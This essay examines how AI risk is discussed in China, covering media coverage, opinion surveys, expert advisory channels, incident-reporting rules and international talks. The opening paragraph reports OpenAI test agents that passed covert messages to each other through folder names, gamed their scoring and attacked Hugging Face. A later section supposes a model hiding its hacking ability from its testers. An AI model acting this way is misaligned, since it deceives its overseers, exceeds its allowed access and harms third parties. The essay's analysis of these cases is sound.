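Xinzhiyuan explained that OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. When the agents got stuck, they found a way to leave messages for one another in folder names. One of them worked out how to calculate the answers directly, but the agents acted on the false assumption that the scorer would also check whether they had used the proper method. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check. This account, which doesn't depend on the AI being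 malicious, gives a non-specialist a much better idea of how an AI can get out of control than an official warning about "loss of control" does.

Other outlets preferred stories about evil machines. On 9 August the technology account 字母榜 published *人类最恐惧的事情还是发生了：AI们拉了个群密谋大事* (2026) (roughly, "What humanity fears most has happened: the AIs started a group chat to plot something big"). The article was about a talk by two OpenAI researchers at a security conference in Las Vegas. The headline makes the agents sound like conspirators, but according to Xinzhiyuan, they were trying to pass a test.

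Internet users made a patriotic joke about an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. According to the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条's *OpenAI模型「越狱」入侵Hugging Face 终靠中国智谱GLM-5.2紧急救场* (2026), they said that an American company hacked by its own country's model could only turn to a Chinese one to save it. Hugging Face had used the Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Global Times also emphasised the Chinese model's rescue, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *環時：美國AI開源社區遭入侵 靠中國智譜GLM5.2大模型救場*. The joke doesn't show that users ignored the danger, and some of them may not have been in mainland China, since the Hong Kong report doesn't identify them or their platform.

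In September, commercial media gave just as much attention to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before Anthropic, of gambling with people's lives. The next day, the business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished two long articles from WeChat accounts.

In *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, 尹 (2026) contrasted engineers building powerful AI on their laptops with the military controls of the Manhattan Project, and complained that there wasn't even a decent international framework for regulating the technology. 尹 also reported Coxon's view that competition made compromises on safety almost inevitable, particularly now that new Chinese rivals had joined the race. The editor who printed this clearly didn't think every mention of Chinese competition was too dangerous.

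The other article, *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because it expects a less careful rival to take the lead if it stops. It also explained the weakened February 2026 version of Anthropic's pledge to pause, under which the company would slow down only if it was ahead and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

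The technology site Ifanr (爱范儿) counted seven AI insiders who had issued warnings in four days. Its article on the portal ifeng, *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), quoted them in Chinese and gave web addresses for their original statements, mostly on X, which China blocks. Ifanr also reported that Coxon had left Anthropic about two months before he would have received his shares. He said this meant he could no longer profit from making the company seem more valuable.

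The Paper, which is state-owned, had its own reporter cover the story. Its headline, which Sina reprinted, was *顶尖AI模型训练师离职，炮轰美国科技巨头：拿人类生命下注* (2026), roughly "Top AI model trainer quits and blasts American tech giants for betting with human lives". The description is fair, since both companies are American, but it emphasizes their nationality more than the Huxiu headlines did.

Wall Street News covered Coxon again after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. In *AI如“外星心智”降临地球！辞职帖获破亿浏览后Anthropic前研究员接受采访*, its writer 许超 reported an NBC interview in which Coxon compared building AI to inviting an "alien mind" to Earth. According to the summary at the top, such an AI might get out of control within half a year. This overstated the article, in which Coxon expected only that AI's abilities would be "quite frightening" in six months to a year.

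According to the article, Coxon supported Amodei's proposal and thought the recent statements by the heads of the AI companies were sincere. Global Times had accused the same people of a "hidden agenda" against China. Coxon also said that American companies couldn't solve the problem alone, because without international coordination there would still be an arms race with "other countries". The article didn't name those countries, so Chinese readers had to infer that he probably meant China. The vague phrase may have been Coxon's own, so it isn't evidence of censorship.

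## What surveys show about Chinese public opinion on AI

In surveys, people in China are among the most optimistic in the world about AI, and far more optimistic than Americans. The most widely cited figures come from a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang writes that 69 per cent of its Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

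The China summary of the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 69 per cent as the share of respondents who believe current safeguards are sufficient. Wang's 69 per cent may still be right, since two questions can produce the same percentage, or she may have copied the wrong line. In either case, the summary reports that only 10 per cent think the risks outweigh the benefits.

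### What the large surveys asked

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers an online survey of 48,340 people, with just over 1,000 in each country, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers matched the samples to national statistics on gender, age and region as far as they could.

| View | China | All 47 countries |
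|---|---|---|
| Accept or approve of AI | 92% | 72% |
| Current safeguards are sufficient | 69% | 43% |
| AI regulation is needed | 63% | 70% |
| Aware of AI laws or policies in their own country | 49% | 17% |
| Unsure whether to trust online content, as AI may have made it | 70% | 70% |
| Worried that AI content or bots are manipulating elections | 58% | 64% |

Two-thirds of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and half had experienced some. They were slightly less likely than average to say that regulation is needed, perhaps because so many thought they already had enough of it. The answer on elections is odd because China has no competitive national elections, so many people were probably thinking of other countries.

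The researchers also randomly assigned each respondent a description of generative AI, AI that helps doctors, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. Questions about AI in society then referred to that description. Many respondents who approved of "AI" had therefore just read about a tool for diagnosing cancer, so their approval is weak evidence of how they view systems that might escape human control.

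The yearly survey by Ipsos, a polling company, has a similar limitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results for spring 2025, when Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries. One statement was "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", which probably made people think of tools such as translation apps more than superintelligence. More than 85 per cent agreed in China and fewer than 45 per cent in the United States, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, an essay on the history behind Chinese enthusiasm for AI. The Chinese share had risen by nine points since 2022.

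Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI. But 79 per cent said they used AI tools without always trusting them, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets surveyed. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that people believe the answers.

The gap between China and the United States almost disappears on the question of jobs. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of online adults in both countries agree that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in India and South Korea.

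All of these surveys sampled people who are online. Such samples tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population, particularly in poorer countries. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remain after adjusting for age and education. That helps, but the adjustment can't show what people who aren't online think.

### Extinction, regulation and a pause

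Few pollsters have asked Chinese people about catastrophic risk from AI, and no nationally representative poll on loss of control seems to be public. The two surveys that come closest have narrower samples.

The first survey followed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) sought reactions from Chinese academia, industry and the public. It found that 27.4 per cent of respondents supported the pause proposed in the letter and 5.65 per cent wanted to pause research on all large models for six months. In an American poll, 51 per cent of adults supported a pause.

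The surveys' samples and wording differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Patriotism doesn't easily explain the gap, because a pause on AI above GPT-4's level would mainly have held back American companies. Fear of the authorities doesn't explain it well either, since respondents could support the letter without criticising anyone in Beijing.

In the same survey, 90.81 per cent of respondents said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. The question did not mention any downsides. Most people will agree to safety rules if the alternative seems to be no rules, but far fewer will agree to stop developing AI.

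*Survey*, an article on how elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI, reports the second survey, of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. It found that 85.31 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI and 6 per cent didn't. (The Jamestown Foundation's version of the article prints "31 percent" instead of 85.31, apparently because the first digits dropped out.) About 61 per cent thought AI wouldn't be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

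The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans have also ranked AI last on a similar list, so the result isn't evidence of anything peculiar to China. It also doesn't mean the students dismissed the danger, since existential risk ranked third among their concerns about AI, after misinformation and surveillance.

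Surveillance came first in the students' answers, which is surprising because it is the AI subject on which the state has most clearly punished a critic. The students were willing to mention it to a stranger, though they named only a use of AI, not a government that uses it. Many of China's future AI researchers and officials will come from this group, so its views matter out of proportion to its numbers, but they are a poor guide to public opinion.

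### Hidden opinions and shaped opinions

Chinese surveys are hard to interpret for two reasons. Some respondents may hide what they think because they fear the authorities will see their answers. Others may answer honestly but hold views that censorship helped shape. For example, someone who never sees posts about self-driving crashes because censors removed them may sincerely tell a pollster that AI is safe.

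Political scientists address the first problem with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think the government is developing AI recklessly". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.4, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. A respondent who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether the sensitive statement was one of them.

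List experiments in China have found much less political support than direct questions have. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg published four list experiments in 2019 and found support for the regime about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. They regard 50 to 70 per cent as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list either.

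No list experiment on AI risk in China seems to have been published, but a crude calculation gives some idea of how much concealment could explain. Subtracting the full 25 points from the 85 per cent who told Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm would leave 60 per cent, still well above the American figure. The correction should be smaller, because telling a surveyor that you dislike an AI product is much safer than saying you dislike the Party.

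In China, 69 per cent say current safeguards are sufficient, but this is a judgment on the government, so people have more reason to hide a negative answer than when asked about AI products. Subtracting 25 points to allow for this leaves 44 per cent, almost exactly the average for all 47 countries. Caution could therefore explain most of China's exceptional confidence in its safeguards, though probably not its enthusiasm for the products.

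A list experiment on AI would need a large sample, because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be around 12 points. The Melbourne survey's Chinese sample, which is about that size, could easily detect a gap as large as the 25 points found on political questions, but it could miss one of 5 or 10 points.

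It also wouldn't help with opinions that censorship has shaped, because people who sincerely hold those opinions aren't hiding anything. Researchers would have to change what people can read, then check whether their views change. In a study published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked them for 18 months. Access alone made little difference, because most students didn't look for sensitive news. The students they also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it, and their political and economic beliefs changed substantially.

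The study wasn't about AI, where the effect would probably be weaker. Chinese readers can already find long, frightening articles about superintelligence on commercial sites, though mostly not the argument that their own government is handling the danger badly.

### Why the debate is quiet

Wang thinks the lack of public resistance to AI in China results from state control and "hardly reflects genuine public consensus". Her argument is about institutions more than private opinion. In the United States, digital rights groups campaign against surveillance, unions press employers over lost jobs, environmentalists fight data centres, and parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. Chinese people may share all of these worries, but since 2012 the state has crushed independent groups, jailed human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, leaving almost nobody to turn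 those worries into pressure.

She adds that AI makes the problem worse. People who want to organise have to find one another, communicate and meet, and surveillance exposes each step. One of her examples is a man who went to a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023 dressed as a surveillance camera. Police questioned him, and the public never learned what happened to him afterwards.

If state control also produced the optimism in the polls, Chinese respondents should be more optimistic than people in freer countries at a similar stage of development. Ipsos' figures allow a rough test of this.

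| Country | Excited about AI, 2026 | Nervous about AI | Trust their government to regulate AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | Under 50% (2025) | No figure |
| India | 79% | 63% (2026) | 65% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% (2026) | 70% |
| Indonesia | 76% | Under 50% (2025) | 76% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% (2026) | 73% |

People in countries without Chinese censorship can give similar answers about AI. China leads on excitement, but only by four points over India and seven over Indonesia, both of which have competitive elections, independent unions and much freer media. South Korea, a rich democracy, is at 74 per cent. On nervousness, China differs from India and Thailand but resembles Indonesia.

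Changes over time are more ambiguous. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Brazilians who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 to 44 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while the share who felt worried rose from half to three-quarters. Optimism in China rose over roughly the same period, but Ipsos measured it with a different question. On that question, optimism also rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, where the press is free, so the rise in China isn't clear evidence that people there missed bad news that Brazilians were free to hear.

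The simplest rival explanation is that people like AI because they find it useful. In the Melbourne survey, 82 per cent of Chinese respondents said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI. In the Ipsos survey, 78 per cent said it would save them time, compared with 56 per cent worldwide. Recent history may also lead them to expect further benefits from technology. As Asterisk points out, China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025, and mobile payments reached people who had never held a bank card. This explanation also fits India and Indonesia.

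Chinese respondents may also trust AI because they trust those in charge of it. When Gillespie and colleagues modelled the answers from all countries together, confidence in institutions and safeguards had by far the strongest link with trust in AI (0.62), followed by expected benefits (0.23). Concern about risks had almost no link (-0.08). More than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public's interest, and most had confidence in the government.

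But these are correlations, and the explanation depends on the answers Chinese people have most reason to falsify. South Korea also fits the explanation poorly. Only 46 per cent of people there trust the government to regulate AI, yet most are excited about AI.

Asterisk gives a less cheerful account. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, while coastal cities grew rich. Many people came to see each new trend as what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus", and believed that anyone who missed it would be left behind for good. They saw learning English this way, then coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees and office workers queued for engineers to install OpenClaw, despite official warnings about it.

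On this view, people may call AI beneficial because they enjoy it or because they think they'll be unemployable without it, and most survey questions can't separate the two. That criticism of the questions is right, but the historical explanation is harder to test. Fear of missing out also isn't unique to China. About half of employees across the 47 countries feel they will be left behind at work if they don't use AI. Pollsters could learn a lot by asking people whether they would be relieved if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

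Wang's case is much stronger on the lack of organised opposition, which none of the rival explanations accounts for. Chinese and American adults are about equally likely to think AI could take their jobs, so ignorance of the threat doesn't explain why Chinese workers are quiet. A worried American can join a union that bargains over AI or a group that lobbies against it, while a Chinese worker can complain online or go to court alone, like the man whose employer replaced him with AI.

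## How warnings reach the leadership without open debate

China's leaders can be informed about AI's dangers even when public debate is quiet, because they hear about them largely from scientists, law professors and state research institutes, and much of that advice is private. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help to shape its rules. He thinks senior scientists often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives tend to dominate.

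The most exclusive channel is the Politburo study session, at which an expert lectures the Party's top leaders. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the official account, which mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

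The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of frontier AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that three months later he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that once AI ran its own training, it could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. He may have told the Politburo the same thing. TC260 included a similar idea in its framework the following year, but by then the idea was common enough that the drafters could have found it elsewhere.

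Internal reports called neican (内参, "internal reference") reach a wider range of officials. Journalists at Xinhua and other state outlets write them for officials only, and the reports can cover failures that the same outlets would never print. No neican on AI risk seems to have become public, so outsiders can't tell how often or how frankly these reports discuss the subject.

Scholars can also draft laws themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft)*, by Zhang, Yang and other professors, sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse. AI Safety in China reports that three groups had published proposals by April 2026. The early drafts described in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) included special oversight of large models and a requirement to align artificial general intelligence with human values. Drafting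 a law is a fairly safe way to criticise policy, because scholars can point out what is missing while assuming that the state will fix it.

### How a magazine article became Article 20

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes Chinese rule-making as a funnel with four layers. Events in the economy and society create a problem, and Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue over solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and Party and government bodies write the rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

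His best example is Article 20 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. It requires companies whose algorithms assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. This has little to do with the usual concerns of the CAC, which wanted the rules mainly to control which news and posts apps promote.

In September 2020 Renwu, a magazine under a state-owned publisher, ran a long exposé of Meituan and Ele.me, which together control 98 per cent of the food delivery market. It drew on the work of Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying delivery riders. The companies' algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and some died. The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many people dismissed as cosmetic. A leading television anchor demanded that platforms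 treat riders as "people, not machines".

In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies told them not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. The next month the CAC published draft rules for comment that included protections for workers. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the Renwu article had prompted these protections.

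The CAC needs such advisers because it knows more about controlling content than about AI. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The responsible bureau sends its draft to others in the CAC and then to other ministries before publishing it for public comment. Officials then revise the text and consult the ministries again.

The CAC is also unusually responsive to public anger, which Sheehan attributes to its job of monitoring and censoring online discussion. Officials learn what people are complaining about through the same system that keeps the complaints from spreading. They were much less willing to hear from the riders directly. Police often detained the leaders of their strikes, and a prominent labour organiser was arrested soon after a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021.

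Companies can influence the rules as well. In 2020 Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in state media. Two years later the CAC used it in the title of a regulation. The CAC also adopted Tencent's broad definition, so the rules covered AI-generated text and much other content not usually called deepfakes.

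A warning about loss of control depends much more on whether officials listen to scientists, because there is no public anger for the CAC to notice. China had about six million delivery riders in 2020, and millions of customers met them at the door, but no comparable group in China has suffered from an AI system escaping its operators.

### What the leading scientists believe

The best-known scientists agree that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon and about what to do. The table draws on profiles by Singer and colleagues and on Logogram's essay about three of the scientists, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

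| Who | Position | Main worry | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University | A "new species" far more powerful than people, or malicious people using it | Joint warnings and red lines with foreign scientists |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; heads an AI safety institute in Beijing | Extinction caused by superintelligence | Go slower; give AI its own moral intuition |
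| Xue Lan | Policy scholar at Tsinghua; adviser to the State Council | Large-scale misuse and irreversible loss of control | International governance; safety research as a shared public good |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University; chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Sudden disasters, and slow harm such as a flood of poor AI-written text | Faster work on defences |
| Zhou Bowen | Directs Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety research lagging behind AI's abilities | Improve both at the same rate |
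| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's AI institute | AI that is already unreliable and hard to control | Thorough testing, and laws against misuse |

Yao is the bluntest. He told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Huang has been thinking about superintelligence for longer, since at least 2015, but has consistently expected human-level AI only around 2045. The two men might give a Politburo member very different answers about how urgent the problem is.

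They also differ on whether to slow down. Zeng told People's Daily that slowing down would be better. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but in 2025 he said the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. But BAAI, which he chairs, hasn't produced much safety research.

Zhou calls his position the "45-degree law", after the line on a graph where safety and ability rise equally. His laboratory is one of China's most active in safety research and does some of the country's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 an official from the state planning commission praised the law at a conference session, so Zhou's idea had reached at least one part of the government. The laboratory's flagship "safe by design" model is less impressive, because according to Logogram its training doesn't obviously differ much from the standard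 methods for frontier models.

Zhang thinks machines can't become truly intelligent if they have to obey people completely, which is awkward for a government that wants AI to remain "always under human control". In 2022 he said "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that neural networks in general are hard to control, and his examples of present harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He is chief scientist at a company that sells AI safeguards, which gives him a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

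Logogram doubts that such statements are propaganda for foreigners, because most of them are in Chinese and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. But some prominent experts may talk about safety partly to appear farsighted. Prominent experts also generally avoid contradicting the Party line, so their silence on a Chinese policy doesn't show that they support it.

Some of their ideas are poorly developed, according to the same essay. In a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, Huang and six colleagues proposed evolutionary algorithms, which improve a system through repeated variation and selection, as a "feasible route" to giving AI human values. In the next paragraph they called this extremely difficult. With open debate, someone would probably have pointed out the contradiction before an official read the paper, though this wouldn't have guaranteed a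 better one.

### Joint statements with Western scientists

Some of the same experts have signed warnings that are stronger than anything in Chinese law. In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese figures signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, issued by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. That October Yao and other Chinese scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings he helps convene. The participants called for coordinated action to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI.

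The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that AI developers shouldn't cross. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, a company that might have to obey those limits.

The "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025 was more urgent than earlier statements, which had treated the danger mostly as a future one. Its signatories wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, Concordia AI reports. They called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines agreed between countries, and more research into AI that is safe by design. Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying signed, as did a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and the Western scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

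These statements have no legal force, but the meetings put foreign scientists in contact with powerful officials. Around the same time, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, who runs the Party in Shanghai and sits on the Politburo. The official accounts mention AI safety but not which dangers they discussed. Hinton spoke publicly about loss of control that week, so he probably raised it with Chen too.

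### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI, and several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seem to have competed for the role during 2024, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris in February 2025, with Tsinghua at its centre. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build it, and Fu Ying promoted it abroad.

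Making the association a network meant the government did not have to choose one member over the others. It also allowed some balance between safety and industry, since one member is an industrial development centre with little background in AI safety. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

CnAISDA can speak to foreign institutes, bring its members together and give them a more prominent platform for advising the government. In July 2025 it organised the Shanghai conference's first plenary session to focus explicitly on safety. It doesn't seem to be able to make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, its website was only in English and it had no apparent budget or staff of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, had about £50 million a year and more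 than 100 staff.

The association's founding document also sounds slightly firmer in English. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Only the English wording would commit someone to deciding in advance how much danger is too much, rather than waiting until somebody is worried.

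Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international discussions, though its founders' concern seems genuine. CnAISDA does not seem to have led to any binding Chinese rule on frontier AI so far. Its founders already advised the government, so its main effect may be to raise their standing.

### Bad news from inside a company

A professor can warn officials about AI in general without knowing what happened in a company's laboratory last week. Suppose a Chinese company's model hides its hacking ability during a test, and an engineer believes her managers plan to release it anyway. She could hope the company files a mandatory report, report the problem herself, talk to a journalist or resign in public.

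China's incident-reporting rules probably wouldn't help warnings reach the leadership. The CAC issued them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. The rules define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has negative effects on the nation, society or economy, according to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025). The cause can be a cyberattack, human action or defective software.

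An agent breaking out of a test and damaging another company's servers could easily qualify as a reportable incident. A model that only deceived its testers hasn't harmed a network yet, so the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Companies would then have to report a loss of control only after it had partly happened. TC260's guidelines on AI incidents don't fill this gap.

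When the rules apply, ordinary network operators have to notify the provincial branch of the CAC within four hours, and the branch has to tell the national office about a major incident within another hour, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. Lawyers disagree about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) describes the duty as covering "relatively large" incidents, such as those affecting more than a million people's personal information, while Latham & Watkins thinks the deadlines apply to smaller ones too. The underlying duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out, and none of those laws was about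 AI that misleads the people testing it.

The engineer could go to the CAC herself, but no law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers seems to be in force. Concordia AI reports that in 2025 scholars added such protection to one of the draft AI laws, which suggests they saw a gap. Few people would know about the test, so her employer could probably guess who had reported it.

The press is a harder route for the engineer than it was for the delivery riders. There were millions of riders, sociologists had already interviewed many of them, and anyone who ordered food could check the story. The engineer's evidence is on her employer's computers, and a journalist who wanted to print it would need a brave editor and a way to confirm it.

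A researcher at a Chinese laboratory could also resign and publicly explain why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Chinese readers learned about his resignation in detail, but no researcher at a leading Chinese laboratory seems to have done the same. Chinese platforms could delete such a statement and would know who had posted it. American companies can also make life difficult for former employees, but they can't get a post removed from every large platform in the country.

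Someone who wants to warn the leadership may do best to speak privately with a former professor who advises the government. This could work very well, but it depends on whom they know. The Cognitive Revolution podcast reports that China has no independent non-profit sector for AI safety like the American one, and that universities do similar work instead. Professors may depend on the state or on companies for funding, computing power and jobs for their students. One professor told the podcast's host that colleagues didn't read "AI 2027" because it was "too political".

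### The warnings in Wuhan

In one well-documented case, Chinese officials suppressed an informed warning. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading false information. Officials didn't publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. Li died of it in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March after a central government investigation.

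After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Chinese government had built an electronic network so that hospitals could report outbreaks directly to national health authorities, but hospitals in Wuhan reportedly deferred to local officials instead. A four-hour deadline has the same weakness, because the four hours start only when someone admits there has been an incident. Renwu, the magazine that later helped the delivery riders, also published an interview with an early whistleblower about the virus. Sheehan mentions that censors removed it.

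The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Wuhan's officials hid a local crisis from their superiors, whereas the leading AI companies deal with national regulators weekly and sometimes daily, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Official texts now list deception and loss of control as risks, so an engineer worried about either could describe her concern in the government's own words. An AI incident might also damage foreign systems first, and the victims could publicise it without Beijing's consent.

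In one respect, though, an AI warning would be easier to suppress. Several doctors in Wuhan could recognise the disease independently because sick people kept arriving at their hospitals. If a model behaves dangerously in a single test, the only evidence may be a log file that the company can delete.

### Whether expert channels work better than open debate

Supporters of the Chinese approach could argue that public debate is noisy because companies exaggerate, commentators seek attention, and politicians wait to see what is popular. In China, one scientist can explain a danger to the whole Politburo in an afternoon, and the same officials can then order several ministries to act. American scientists and executives have warned the public for years, but open debate hasn't always protected their policy gains. Singer and colleagues note that Donald Trump rescinded the country's main executive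 order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025.

The quick official warnings about OpenClaw support this argument, because nobody had to win an election or persuade a hostile legislature first. Concordia AI reports that the industry alliance then tested the program's security and collected good practice from cloud companies.

Two other quick responses fit the argument less well, because their speed was partly due to public outcry that the government allowed. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's went viral, and by April a legislative committee had proposed banning such fakes when they infringed people's rights to their own likeness. A popular face-swapping app caused another outcry that August, and the CAC had issued rules by November. Sheehan thinks those rules were too vague, and the CAC later had to replace much of them with better ones.

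Expert channels also depend heavily on a few institutions. CAICT ranks AI risks for policymakers, tests models, leads technical committees and manages the companies' voluntary commitments. In 2025 it ranked loss of control low. If that ranking was wrong, other insiders such as Yao or Zhou were best placed to correct it, and the public had little chance to see whether they tried.

Private advice probably works best for dangers that scientists can already describe from published research. It works less well when the crucial fact is known only inside one company, to people who could lose their jobs by reporting it. The CAC could reduce that problem without allowing a freer press. It could require companies to report dangerous behaviour in tests as well as actual damage, and to give their staff a confidential way to report it to someone other than their employer.

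## China's record in international talks on AI risk

China has joined several broad international statements on AI risk since 2023 but has not joined most of the detailed ones. The United States has also refused some, including one that China signed. In 2026 the two governments focused on talks with each other. By late November they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. American officials say they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but only the dialogue and the channel appear in writing.

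### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems controlling them. They promised little beyond further research and meetings. China was not part of a separate understanding reached at the summit between some Western-aligned governments and leading companies on testing models before release.

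At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain rejected. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risk, so China's signature is weak evidence that it is concerned about that risk.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the Foreign Ministry leading for China and the National Security Council and State Department for the United States, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* (2026). The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. Two years later,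 World Journal reported that there had been no second session. The Foreign Ministry's weak position within China may have contributed to the delay.

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make, because neither country was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. It also didn't cover AI systems that might interpret radar and satellite data, whose mistakes could mislead the people making the decision. Little further cooperation followed before May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

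### Military declarations

China's record on military AI is similar. In February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general "call to action" at a conference in The Hague on responsible military AI. China declined to endorse the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported at the follow-up conference in Seoul in September 2024. It also has not joined a separate American-led declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed.

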